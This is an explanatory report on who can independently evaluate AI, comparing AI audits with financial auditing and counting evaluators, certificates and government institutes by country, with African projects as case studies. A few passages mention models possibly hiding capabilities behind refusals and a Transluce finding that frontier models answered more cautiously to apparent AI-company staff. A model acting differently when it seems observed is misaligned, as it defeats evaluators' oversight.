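# Which firms and countries will be able to evaluate AI independently

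## What independent AI evaluation involves and how financial auditing compares

Independent AI evaluation is the assessment of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, by a body that neither built nor sells the system and that controls its own methods and conclusions. It is part of AI assurance, which covers all testing, auditing and certification of AI, including companies' checks on themselves. Most known evaluators work in a few rich countries, but people use the systems they assess almost everywhere. It is unclear whether the work will spread or whether a few firms in a few countries will do most of it. Financial auditing is a natural comparison because it is an older trade with a similar purpose, and four networks of firms dominate it.

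Demand for outside AI evaluators is growing fast. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers US proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

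There is still little agreement on who is qualified to evaluate AI. The White House accord behind the December pledge calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter entry rules. But in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the science journalist Krywko also found no standard for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI company entails.

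### Three kinds of work

People use the word "audit" for jobs that have little in common, and some of these jobs may be more likely than others to become concentrated in a few firms or countries.

One job is to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous capabilities. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In a typical test, evaluators give the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, then run it many times and count the successes. A model that refuses the task may still be able to do it, so evaluators also want a "helpful-only" version that the developer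 has not trained to refuse. Even then, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the evaluators find.

A second job is auditing AI systems already in use for error and bias. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The core arithmetic of a bias audit can be simple. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and passes 80 of the men and 56 of the women. The pass rates are 40% and 28%, so women pass at 0.7 times the rate of men. It is harder to determine whether the records are complete, which groups to compare, whether the tool's scores predict good work, and what employers do with those scores. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the New York law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

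The third is certifying a company's management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it handles faults. A certifier reads the policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own policies. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that any particular system is accurate or safe. A maker of hospital software could hold one even if its triage tool performed badly for some patients, as long as it had a working process for finding and handling such failures.

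The three jobs need different resources. In typical cases the needs look like this:

| | Testing a frontier model | Auditing a deployed system | Certifying management processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Machine learning, software engineering, statistics, experts in the hazard (cyberattack, biology) | Statistics, the field of use (medicine, hiring, lending), law, interviewing | Audit practice, knowledge of the standard, enough AI to judge the evidence |
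| Computing power | High, above all for long tasks or for running a large model oneself | Usually low to moderate | Almost none |
| Access | The model before release, versions without refusals, ideally its reasoning and internals | Outputs, records of decisions, data on the people affected | Documents, records, staff |
| Local knowledge | Low for most hazards, higher for languages and local misuse | High | Moderate: language, law, business practice |

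The skills needed to audit AI are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it doesn't cover. Few organisations could staff an audit of frontier AI that way, though an evaluator that tests for only one hazard needs far fewer specialists.

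Computing costs vary widely with the test. Dias's policy brief *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* cites a Stanford benchmark run that covered 30 language models. The run cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time for the open ones. Those figures date from 2022, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply since. But the run asked the models short questions, and a test in which a model works on its own for hours uses far more computing per attempt. According to the brief, renting cloud processors can cost from about $500 to $64,000 a month, and the upper end is more than most university groups and charities can afford.

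Distant evaluators are weakest on local knowledge. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used English-language bias test, covers race, religion, gender and several other traits but leaves out caste, which matters a great deal in India. Before running their first experiment, Indian evaluators who adapted the test had to go through the question templates by hand, adding and dropping some, and hire people to judge whether the results made sense locally. They also translated the questions into seven languages by machine, had human translators check the translations, and devised new metrics. Dias gives this as an example of how long such work takes, and it is also work that an expert in San Francisco could pay for but could not easily do.

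### Third parties and the accreditation chain

Assessors sort themselves by their relation to the thing they assess. In a first-party assessment a developer checks its own system. In a second-party assessment someone with an interest in the product does the checking, most often a customer: a hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool before buying it, say. A third-party assessor is neither the supplier nor the customer. (Usage is loose. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, interviewed for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, called certifiers the "second party", but in the international vocabulary of conformity assessment they are third parties.)

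An evaluator can be a third party without being independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or vendors they select. "Entirely" is a little strong, since government institutes also test models, but the description fits most private work. Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern their evaluators. It also asks that companies do no other significant business with their evaluators and make no payment that depends on the findings.

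For management certification a formal chain exists to deal with the problem of who checks the checker, and it has four links:

1. A standards body writes the requirements. For ISO/IEC 42001 these were the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write standards but certify nobody.
2. An accreditation body, usually one per country and often with government backing, examines certifiers and confirms that they are competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service is one.
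3. An accredited certifier audits a company against the standard and issues a certificate, or declines to.
4. The client, the company that holds the certificate, shows it to customers and regulators.

In this chain, the client pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. The hope is that certifiers will care more about keeping their accreditation than about pleasing a client. The chain works only where the bodies in the middle have staff who understand AI, and Dias reports, citing one interviewee, that certification bodies in many developing economies lack the money and people to add AI to their work. Frontier testing has no such chain. Brundage and colleagues propose one, with accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" above them. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so the proposal comes partly from the people it would regulate.

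### How a financial audit works

Each year, a company's managers draw up accounts of what it owns, owes, earned and spent. Investors and lenders rely on those figures but can't inspect the company's records, and managers have reasons to make the figures look better than they are. Most countries therefore require large or listed companies to have an outside auditor check the accounts. In many countries, shareholders formally appoint the auditor, usually on the board's recommendation. In the United States, a committee of directors chooses the auditor for listed companies. The company pays the auditor in both cases.

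The auditor works out where a serious error or fraud is most likely, looks at the company's internal controls, such as who must approve a payment, and then tests samples rather than checking every transaction. It might write to a bank to confirm a balance, attend a stock count in a warehouse, or trace a sale from the ledger back to a signed contract. At the end it publishes an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture "in all material respects", meaning free of errors big enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on them. If the auditor objects to one part of the accounts, it can qualify the opinion, and if it finds the accounts misleading as a whole, it can issue an adverse one. If it can't get the evidence it needs, it can decline to give an opinion.

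The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting "expectations gap" between this limited mandate and the public's belief that a clean audit proves nobody committed fraud.

Two sets of rules govern financial auditing. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) cover how companies prepare their accounts, including when they may count a sale as income and how they value a building. International Standards on Auditing (ISA) cover how auditors plan their work, how much evidence they gather and what they write. Most countries use IFRS for listed companies. The big exception is the United States, where domestic companies follow national rules. Public inspectors check the auditors. Congress created the American inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the 2002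 Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the Big Four, audit most of the world's largest companies. Each is a network of member firms, which are legally separate national businesses that share a name, methods and training. The KPMG firm in Kenya has its own partners, who answer to Kenyan law, but much of the value of its signature on an audit report comes from the network.

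### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI evaluation most resembles financial auditing in its commercial arrangements, because in both fields the organisation being examined normally pays the examiner. Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by challenging it. AI evaluators have the same incentive to avoid disputes with clients, and weaker rules to counter it. Fathom found no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest in AI assurance, and found that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies whose systems they might assess.

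Outsiders also can't tell good work from bad in AI evaluation or auditing, at least until something goes wrong. Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Buyers rely on reputation instead, and a very large company looking for an evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names. This pattern, familiar from auditing, makes it hard for a competent newcomer to win clients, particularly one in a country that buyers don't associate with AI.

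The analogy is weaker when it comes to criteria, because a financial auditor compares accounts with written rules, whereas most AI evaluators have to settle the criteria first. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds tools for evaluation, said that she helps the client define what "good" means in every engagement. One client, a carmaker, worried that an AI navigation aid would distract drivers, and her team had to invent a test because no existing one covered that. This makes results from different evaluators hard to compare, so people have to rely on reputation even more than they do in auditing. Management certification is the exception because it has a written standard. It may be closer to the business of testing and certifying consumer products, where, according to Brundage and colleagues, a handful of large organisations dominate by spreading laboratories, field staff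 and accreditations over many kinds of product.

AI systems also keep changing after an evaluation, unlike the accounts for a finished year. Developers update models, change the software around them and alter settings, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their evaluations, which probably favours those with automated tests and a standing relationship with the developer. However, a local evaluator who watches a deployed system year-round could have an edge over a visiting one.

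The biggest difference between financial auditing and AI evaluation is access. British company law, for example, gives an auditor a right to the company's books and to answers from its staff, while an AI evaluator mostly gets what the developer chooses to give. The narrowest form is "black-box" access, where the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view inside the model, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and "white-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. At the start of 2026 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often for a few weeks or days before a release. An evaluator that offends one of the few frontier developers loses access to a large part of what it studies, whereas an accounting firm that offends a client can look for another among thousands.

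An AI model may respond differently depending on who the user appears to be, whereas a ledger reads the same whoever opens it. The research lab Transluce found that frontier models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company staff. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average and that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

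Finally, much AI testing can be done remotely. Stock counts, local company law and national licences have tied financial auditors to places, so even countries without a famous firm needed some auditors of their own. A black-box test needs an internet connection and a budget. This could help an evaluator in Nairobi test an American model, but it could also let an American evaluator serve Kenyan clients without hiring a Kenyan. It's hard to know which effect will be larger. The need for local knowledge makes remote testing harder for deployed systems, but much less so for frontier tests.

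### Measuring concentration

Economists have two standard measures of how far a few firms dominate a market. The four-firm share is the percentage held by the four largest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which runs from near zero, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take an invented market for AI evaluation with six firms:

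| Firm | Share of fees | Headquarters | Where staff do the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | United States | United States 20, India 12, Kenya 8 |
| B | 25% | United States | United States |
| C | 15% | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| D | 10% | United States | United States |
| E | 5% | India | India |
| F | 5% | Kenya | Kenya |

The four-firm share is 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 90%. The HHI is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 2,600. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the top four firms had 22.5% each, the four-firm share would still be 90%, but the HHI would fall to 2,075, because squaring gives extra weight to larger shares.

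Both measures can also describe countries, but the result depends on whether the work is assigned to the firm's headquarters or to the place where people do it. By headquarters, the United States has 75% of this market, the United Kingdom 15%, and India and Kenya 5% each, for an HHI of 5,900. By place of work, the American share drops to 55%, India has 17%, the United Kingdom 15% and Kenya 13%, for an HHI of 3,708. Grouping firms by country automatically raises the index, so the 5,900 can't be compared directly with the 2,600 for firms. The two country figures can be compared with each other, and the gap between them comes entirely from firm A's offices abroad.

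A network of member firms further complicates the count, because the Kenyan member is Kenyan-owned but part of a global business in name and method. The place of work also doesn't determine who decides what to test. Firm A's staff in Kenya might design and publish their own studies, or they might spend their days grading answers for a test that colleagues in California wrote. The fees in the table would be the same either way, but only the first arrangement would build local capacity, meaning people and institutions based in the country that can design, run, repeat and publish evaluations there.

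## How many evaluators exist now, and in which countries

Nobody has published a full count of AI evaluators by country, and there is no worldwide register of them. The partial counts use different units. The British government has counted firms, the auditing organisation Eticas has counted published audits, and standards bodies count certificates. Government institutes are easiest to compare by funding. These figures can't meaningfully be added together, but each gives a rough idea of who does one kind of work and where.

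### British firms

The largest count is in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and producing about £1.01 billion in value added, which is roughly what firms earn minus what they pay their suppliers. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimate, apparently under a £159,725 contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, listed in the government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2023). The figure of 524, which ministers and trade bodies still quote, therefore describes the market in early 2024.

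Most of these firms aren't independent evaluators. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, while 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 are "in-house adopters" that do assurance for their own use of AI. Counting every specialist and diversified firm as a third party gives 266, about half the total. That overstates the number of independent evaluators, because many suppliers sell advice, training or software and never assess anyone's system. The diversified firms also seem to have done very little assurance work. According to DSIT, specialists and developers had 96% of the workforce, which leaves around 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two to three each.

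The specialists are mostly small businesses. A 2023 government study found only 17, though some of the fivefold rise since then may come from a more thorough search. The counts also depend heavily on the definition used. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counted only firms that help to secure AI systems and found 66, of which 14 were specialists. The count of 524 leaves out charities and universities because they don't sell commercial services, which excludes many of the organisations that test frontier models.

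Growth in the third-party market depends on people with scarce skills. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms, especially smaller ones, struggle to attract and keep staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and a particular sector. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Certificates of personal competence exist, but no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues them, so employers can't easily judge their value.

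The government responded by setting up a consortium to build a profession, but it has moved slowly. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the group and announced it in June 2026 in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium is meant to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that developers need to give assessors. All three were still under way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on*. The roadmap had also promised an £11 million innovation fund to open in spring 2026, but techUK's September programme still had a session on what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". A new Centre for AI Measurement, under the National Physical Laboratory, has started. techUK is the technology industry's trade association and advises the consortium, so it has no reason to understate progress,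 but its *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* describes the people now doing the work as "largely piecing it together themselves".

Two forecasts put the British AI assurance market in 2035 at £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. The smaller one extends the growth of the previous five years. The 2024 report is inconsistent about this forecast, because the minister's foreword makes it depend on government action, while the body of the report says the market will reach it even if many barriers remain. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* confirms the second reading. The larger forecast comes from the 2025 roadmap and assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI, but the roadmap doesn't explain the calculation. The two forecasts imply annual growth of about 18% and 30% from £1.01 billion in 2024. BCS includes the condition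 when it repeats the £18.8 billion figure, but techUK's September page omits it. Neither forecast separates third parties from developers, so a market of either size could still consist largely of AI companies selling assurance.

### Published audits of deployed systems

The best-known figure for developing economies counts audits rather than evaluators. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Both authors write for Eticas, which sells such audits and did many of those counted. Galdon Clavell is also president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper urges funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. These interests don't make the count wrong, but Eticas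 would gain if funders followed that recommendation.

To count as an audit, a study had to be a structured, independent assessment of a specific system in use or close to it. It had to examine training data, behaviour or effects, and to produce documented findings. Journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and reports on a country's readiness for AI didn't qualify. Audits by second parties did, so the count is looser on independence than a count of third parties would be. (The line is hard to draw in practice: the paper calls its own audit of a Brazilian hospital tool second-party in the text and third-party in a table.)

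"Fewer than twenty" is a loose figure, and one could defend a number as low as six or as high as thirty-odd. The paper describes eight audits. Five are from Latin America and cover the hospital tool, a child-welfare score, a job-matching system, a teenage-pregnancy predictor in Argentina and face recognition in Buenos Aires. The other three are academic studies from India that tested commercial face and speech recognition services, not particular public systems that used them. Two of the eight audits were never released, which leaves six. The paper also lists lighter assessments, including more than a dozen by GobLab, a university group in Chile, and thirteen by Eticas for the German development agency GIZ, which bring the total past thirty. All of these counts are far below the 234 algorithms that researchers have documented in Latin America's public sector alone.

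The differences between regions are more reliable than the total. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and in South Asia they found them only in India. One team's search will miss some audits, especially those in local languages, but it would have to miss a great many to change this pattern. The count doesn't cover Chinese audits because China is outside all five regions.

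The paper compares these few audits with Britain's 524 firms, but that sets a number of reports against a number of suppliers. Nobody has made the same count of published audits for Europe or North America, where many firms work but few publish. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is a review by Urman and colleagues of research that audited online platforms. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the review found that 84% of the studies used Western samples and 65% of the authors worked at Western institutions. This is a Western skew, but a smaller one than the count of deployed-system audits would suggest.

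### Management certificates

The annual survey by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) doesn't yet include a count of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the worldwide totals for the 16 management standards that are covered. The closest relative of the AI standard among them, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, had 96,709 certificates. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption of the AI standard thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

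Even when ISO publishes a total, it will need careful interpretation. The survey's figure for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, rose from 837,978 certificates in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. Companies can't have earned 76% more certificates for a mature standard in one year, so a change in which certifiers reported must explain much of the increase.

The evidence on countries is fragmentary. In the United States, the certifier Schellman issued the certificates held by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM among the other certificate holders. Accreditation came later in Britain, where the accreditation service was still running a pilot in September 2025. Bologa writes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first certifier accredited under the British scheme in January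 2026. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe almost all the accreditation bodies, certifiers and certified organisations as Northern, but give no numbers.

India is further along than most developing economies. Its standards bureau has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an Indian standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and its accreditation body has recently begun to adapt its framework so that it can approve certifiers. Elsewhere there is interest but little accreditation infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service, BSI and the London think tank Z/Yen have built a consortium of 200 organisations in nearly 70 countries to promote the standard. Joining is much easier for a country than setting up a working accreditation scheme, so the consortium's size is probably better evidence of future demand for certificates than of local supply.

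Older management standards have spread internationally. China, for example, has for years held more ISO 9001 certificates than any other country, and it has a large certification industry. Certification of AI management may spread the same way, since it needs little computing power and no access to unreleased models. But the number of certificates in a country can grow faster than the number of certifiers there. Saudi Arabia's national standards organisation got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI, so counting certificates by holder would credit Saudi Arabia with an assessment done by a British certifier.

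### Testers of frontier models

Testing of frontier models is the most concentrated of the three. The table lists the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum (the group behind the open letter on independence) and other organisations with a public record of evaluating leading general-purpose models. It excludes the government institutes.

| Organisation | Headquarters | Main interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
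| AVERI (Forum) | United States | How to audit frontier developers |
| Collective Intelligence Project (Forum) | United States | Tests that draw on the public's views |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Princeton University (Forum) | United States | Cost and reliability of AI agents |
| Meridian Labs (Forum) | United States | Evaluation software |
| METR (Forum) | United States | Long tasks that models do alone |
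| RAND (Forum) | United States | Biological and security risks |
| SecureBio (Forum) | United States | Biological risks |
| Transluce (Forum) | United States | Tools for studying model behaviour |
| FAR.AI | United States | Attacks on safeguards |
| Gray Swan AI | United States | Attacks on safeguards |
| Apollo Research | United Kingdom | Deception by models |
| Irregular | Israel | Cyberattack |
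| Giskard | France | Bias, false statements, security |
| PRISM Eval | France | Attacks on safeguards |
| Concordia AI | China | Monitoring of frontier risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Frontier risks; also builds models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | China | Safety benchmarks |

All eight founding members of the Forum and ten of the 17 organisations in the table are American. The table isn't complete, and it favours groups that publish in English. It also groups together very different kinds of organisation. AVERI, where Brundage works, develops methods and standards and doesn't aim to audit companies itself, while METR runs its own experiments on models.

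Even fewer evaluators get access to models before release. When OpenAI and Anthropic describe outside testing of a new model, the private organisations they repeatedly name are METR and SecureBio (both American), Apollo Research (British) and Irregular (Israeli). Developers choose their testers, and one that has worked with METR before knows its methods and has already agreed the terms of access. An unknown group in São Paulo would have to be much better or much cheaper to replace METR.

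### Government institutes

AI safety institutes may not spread frontier testing much more widely, judging by their budgets, even though any government can set one up. The two sources that compare these budgets disagree. Dias gives figures for six jurisdictions that average about $41 million, while Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute at $10 million and a few dozen staff. Much of the gap comes from what Dias's figures cover.

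| Jurisdiction | Dias's figure (US$) | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 82 million | A budget request for 2025; for 2024 Congress had allowed the institute up to $10 million |
| United Kingdom | 65 million | A 2024 estimate; the institute's own figure is £66 million a year |
| European Union | 51 million | The AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| Canada | 36.5 million | C$50 million spread over five years, so about $7 million a year |
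| Brazil | 7 million | Trust and safety within a national AI plan |
| India | 2 million | Trust and safety within a five-year national AI mission |

Dias presents the four larger sums as 2025 allocations. With $10 million for the United States and $7 million for Canada, the average of the six falls to about $24 million and the median to just under $9 million. So $10 million is a fair guess for a typical institute but too low for the average, which Britain and the EU pull up. The British institute also has an unusually large technical staff, with more than 100 people. Even the corrected funding figures mix different years and purposes, so I would trust them only for orders of magnitude.

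India and Brazil each put about 0.16% of their national AI programmes into trust and safety, based on Dias's figures and the programme totals in Galdon Clavell and Magaard ($1.25 billion for India and $4.25 billion for Brazil). Neither source gives a budget for Kenya. Kenya joined the international network of institutes before it had a working institute, so membership is weak evidence that a country can test AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count both Kenya and Singapore as members from the Global South. Dias follows the International Monetary Fund in classing Singapore as an advanced economy, and so counts Kenya as the only developing country in the network.

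More institutes wouldn't necessarily mean more audits of hospital tools or welfare systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that the institutes look only at frontier models. The British roadmap supports this claim for Britain, where the institute's remit is the security risks of advanced AI.

### China as a second centre

China has the strongest claim to be a second centre of frontier testing. It has leading AI developers and, according to Dias, 15% of the world's clusters of AI processors, against 75% for the United States. Unlike the United States, it also has a national rule that requires companies to test. Since 2023, companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. More than 300 services had registered by spring 2025.

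Under China's official guidance, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer can run the assessment itself or hire a third party. This gives Chinese evaluators steady work, but much of it concerns political content and other matters specific to Chinese law, and would be of little use to a buyer in Brazil or Kenya.

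Other Chinese work is closer to what METR or SecureBio does. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, tracks the risks of leading Chinese and foreign models in areas such as cyberattack and biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for similar dangers, but it also builds models, so it isn't independent in the sense used here. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, launched in 2025, is a network of existing bodies like these. It isn't in the table above because it has no published budget of its own.

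For now, China looks more like a separate market for AI evaluation than a competitor for the same clients. American developers don't give Chinese evaluators their unreleased models and are very unlikely to start soon. It matters less whether Chinese developers give foreign evaluators early access, because many of the best Chinese models have downloadable weights that anyone with enough computing power can test. Few Western buyers would rely on a report from a Chinese state body, but governments that already use Chinese models might.

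### What the counts miss

None of these figures measures quality. A World Privacy Forum review cited by DSIT found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm. A 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, found that only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. A country could therefore have many assurance firms but few people with experience of an audit.

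Evaluators also don't publish how much work they have booked, so nobody knows how many of the promised audits METR or Apollo Research could take on at once under the December pledge to the White House, or how many of Britain's 12,572 assurance workers could help. If the experienced groups are already full, new demand will go either to newcomers or to large consultancies that can hire quickly.

Clients keep some audits private. Eticas says it has carried out several hundred audits and assessments over the past decade, but it knows of only one second-party audit of a deployed system in Latin America that has been published in full, its own study of the Brazilian hospital tool. Its report on the child-welfare score, which covers 3.9 million children, went to the client in March 2020 and was never published. A low count of published audits may therefore reflect secrecy as well as a lack of auditors,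 and there is no way to tell from the count how much each contributes.

Counts by headquarters also don't show foreign firms' local offices, which may be a large part of the market. The 2025 British roadmap gives figures of 524 companies operating in the UK and, without explanation, 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The smaller number may leave out some kinds of supplier. But if it counts only firms headquartered in Britain, about seven in ten of the firms in that market belong to companies based elsewhere.

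## What evaluators in developing economies have been able to do

The small number of published audits in developing economies has at least three possible explanations. These countries may lack skilled people and equipment, nobody may be paying for the work, or evaluators may depend on models, computing power and scoring rules that somebody else controls. Each problem needs a different remedy, since training courses won't help much if graduates can't find clients or can't get access to the systems they are hired to audit. Project records and interviews with practitioners give some idea of which obstacles matter most.

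### Twelve African projects

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that taking part in an evaluation is different from controlling it. They divide control into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access a test needs. Suppose a Ugandan team writes its own test of a chatbot and runs it on free credits from the chatbot's maker. The team has design authority, but the maker can stop the work by ending the credits.

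The study looked for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. The team closely examined 47 of more than 200 sources and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project from public documents, recording who held each kind of authority and how independent the African participants were.

| Project | Work | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
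| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual joint test | Kenya judged answers in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
| Agent joint test | Kenya wrote fraud tasks | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Tested models on herbal remedies from ten African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Tested an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
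| Uhura | Science and truthfulness questions in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three translated tests, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Built and tested a small language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Built and tested speech recognition | African | African | High |
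| SAfriSenti, South Africa | Sentiment in tweets, five languages | African | African | High |
| Qhala, Kenya | Critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in African universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |

African teams led the design in eight of the twelve projects but fully controlled the infrastructure in only two. The researchers rated only those two as highly independent.

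Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so they accept that the link with infrastructure is partly built in. They argue that the cases also show that design authority alone never raised a team above "partial", but their coding rules practically guarantee that too. They reserve "high" for teams that control the running of the test, and give "partial" to teams that control the design but rely on resources someone could withdraw. The real finding is how many African teams ended up in each position, which the definitions don't determine, though twelve projects with good public documentation are a thin basis for it.

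The ratings also depend on how the researchers classified funding. They counted a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project, but counted free credits from a cloud or AI company as only partly the evaluator's. Sunbird's high rating therefore depends on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. That seems fair for a single study, although the grant is also temporary.

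A high rating here doesn't mean the evaluator was a third party. Sunbird and Lelapa tested models they had built, and SAfriSenti adapted existing models for its own research. Uhura is closer to an outside test, since it covered commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked there. None of the twelve projects documents access to a company's model before release, so none could have influenced whether the company released it.

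Hardware was less of a barrier than one might expect. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of high-end graphics processor time. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the price of equipment didn't shut out the African hospitals that supplied the scans. Ten of that study's co-authors are from African institutions, and all ten are credited with collecting images. According to Adan and colleagues, those hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and a say in the evaluation.

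Keeping an evaluation going is harder. IrokoBench drew on five separate short-term sources of money, credits or model access, and none of the five benchmarking projects documents any computing beyond its own study. A benchmark that nobody can afford to rerun goes out of date as soon as developers release new models. The companies' credit programmes do little to help, since none renews automatically and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

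It is unclear how much of this is specific to Africa. University labs in Europe and North America also depend on grants and credits, and the researchers say that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent testing. The researchers have not yet coded any of those university labs for comparison.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes allows only a partial comparison, because most of its members are rich countries. It has published three joint tests. In the pilot, in November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one of Meta's Llama models. The American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the report names no African participant in that analysis. The February 2025 test covered cyberattacks and harmful answers in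 ten languages. The July 2025 test covered AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system.

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did. The figures below are numbers of exercises.

| Institute | Recorded role | Led a part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
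| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

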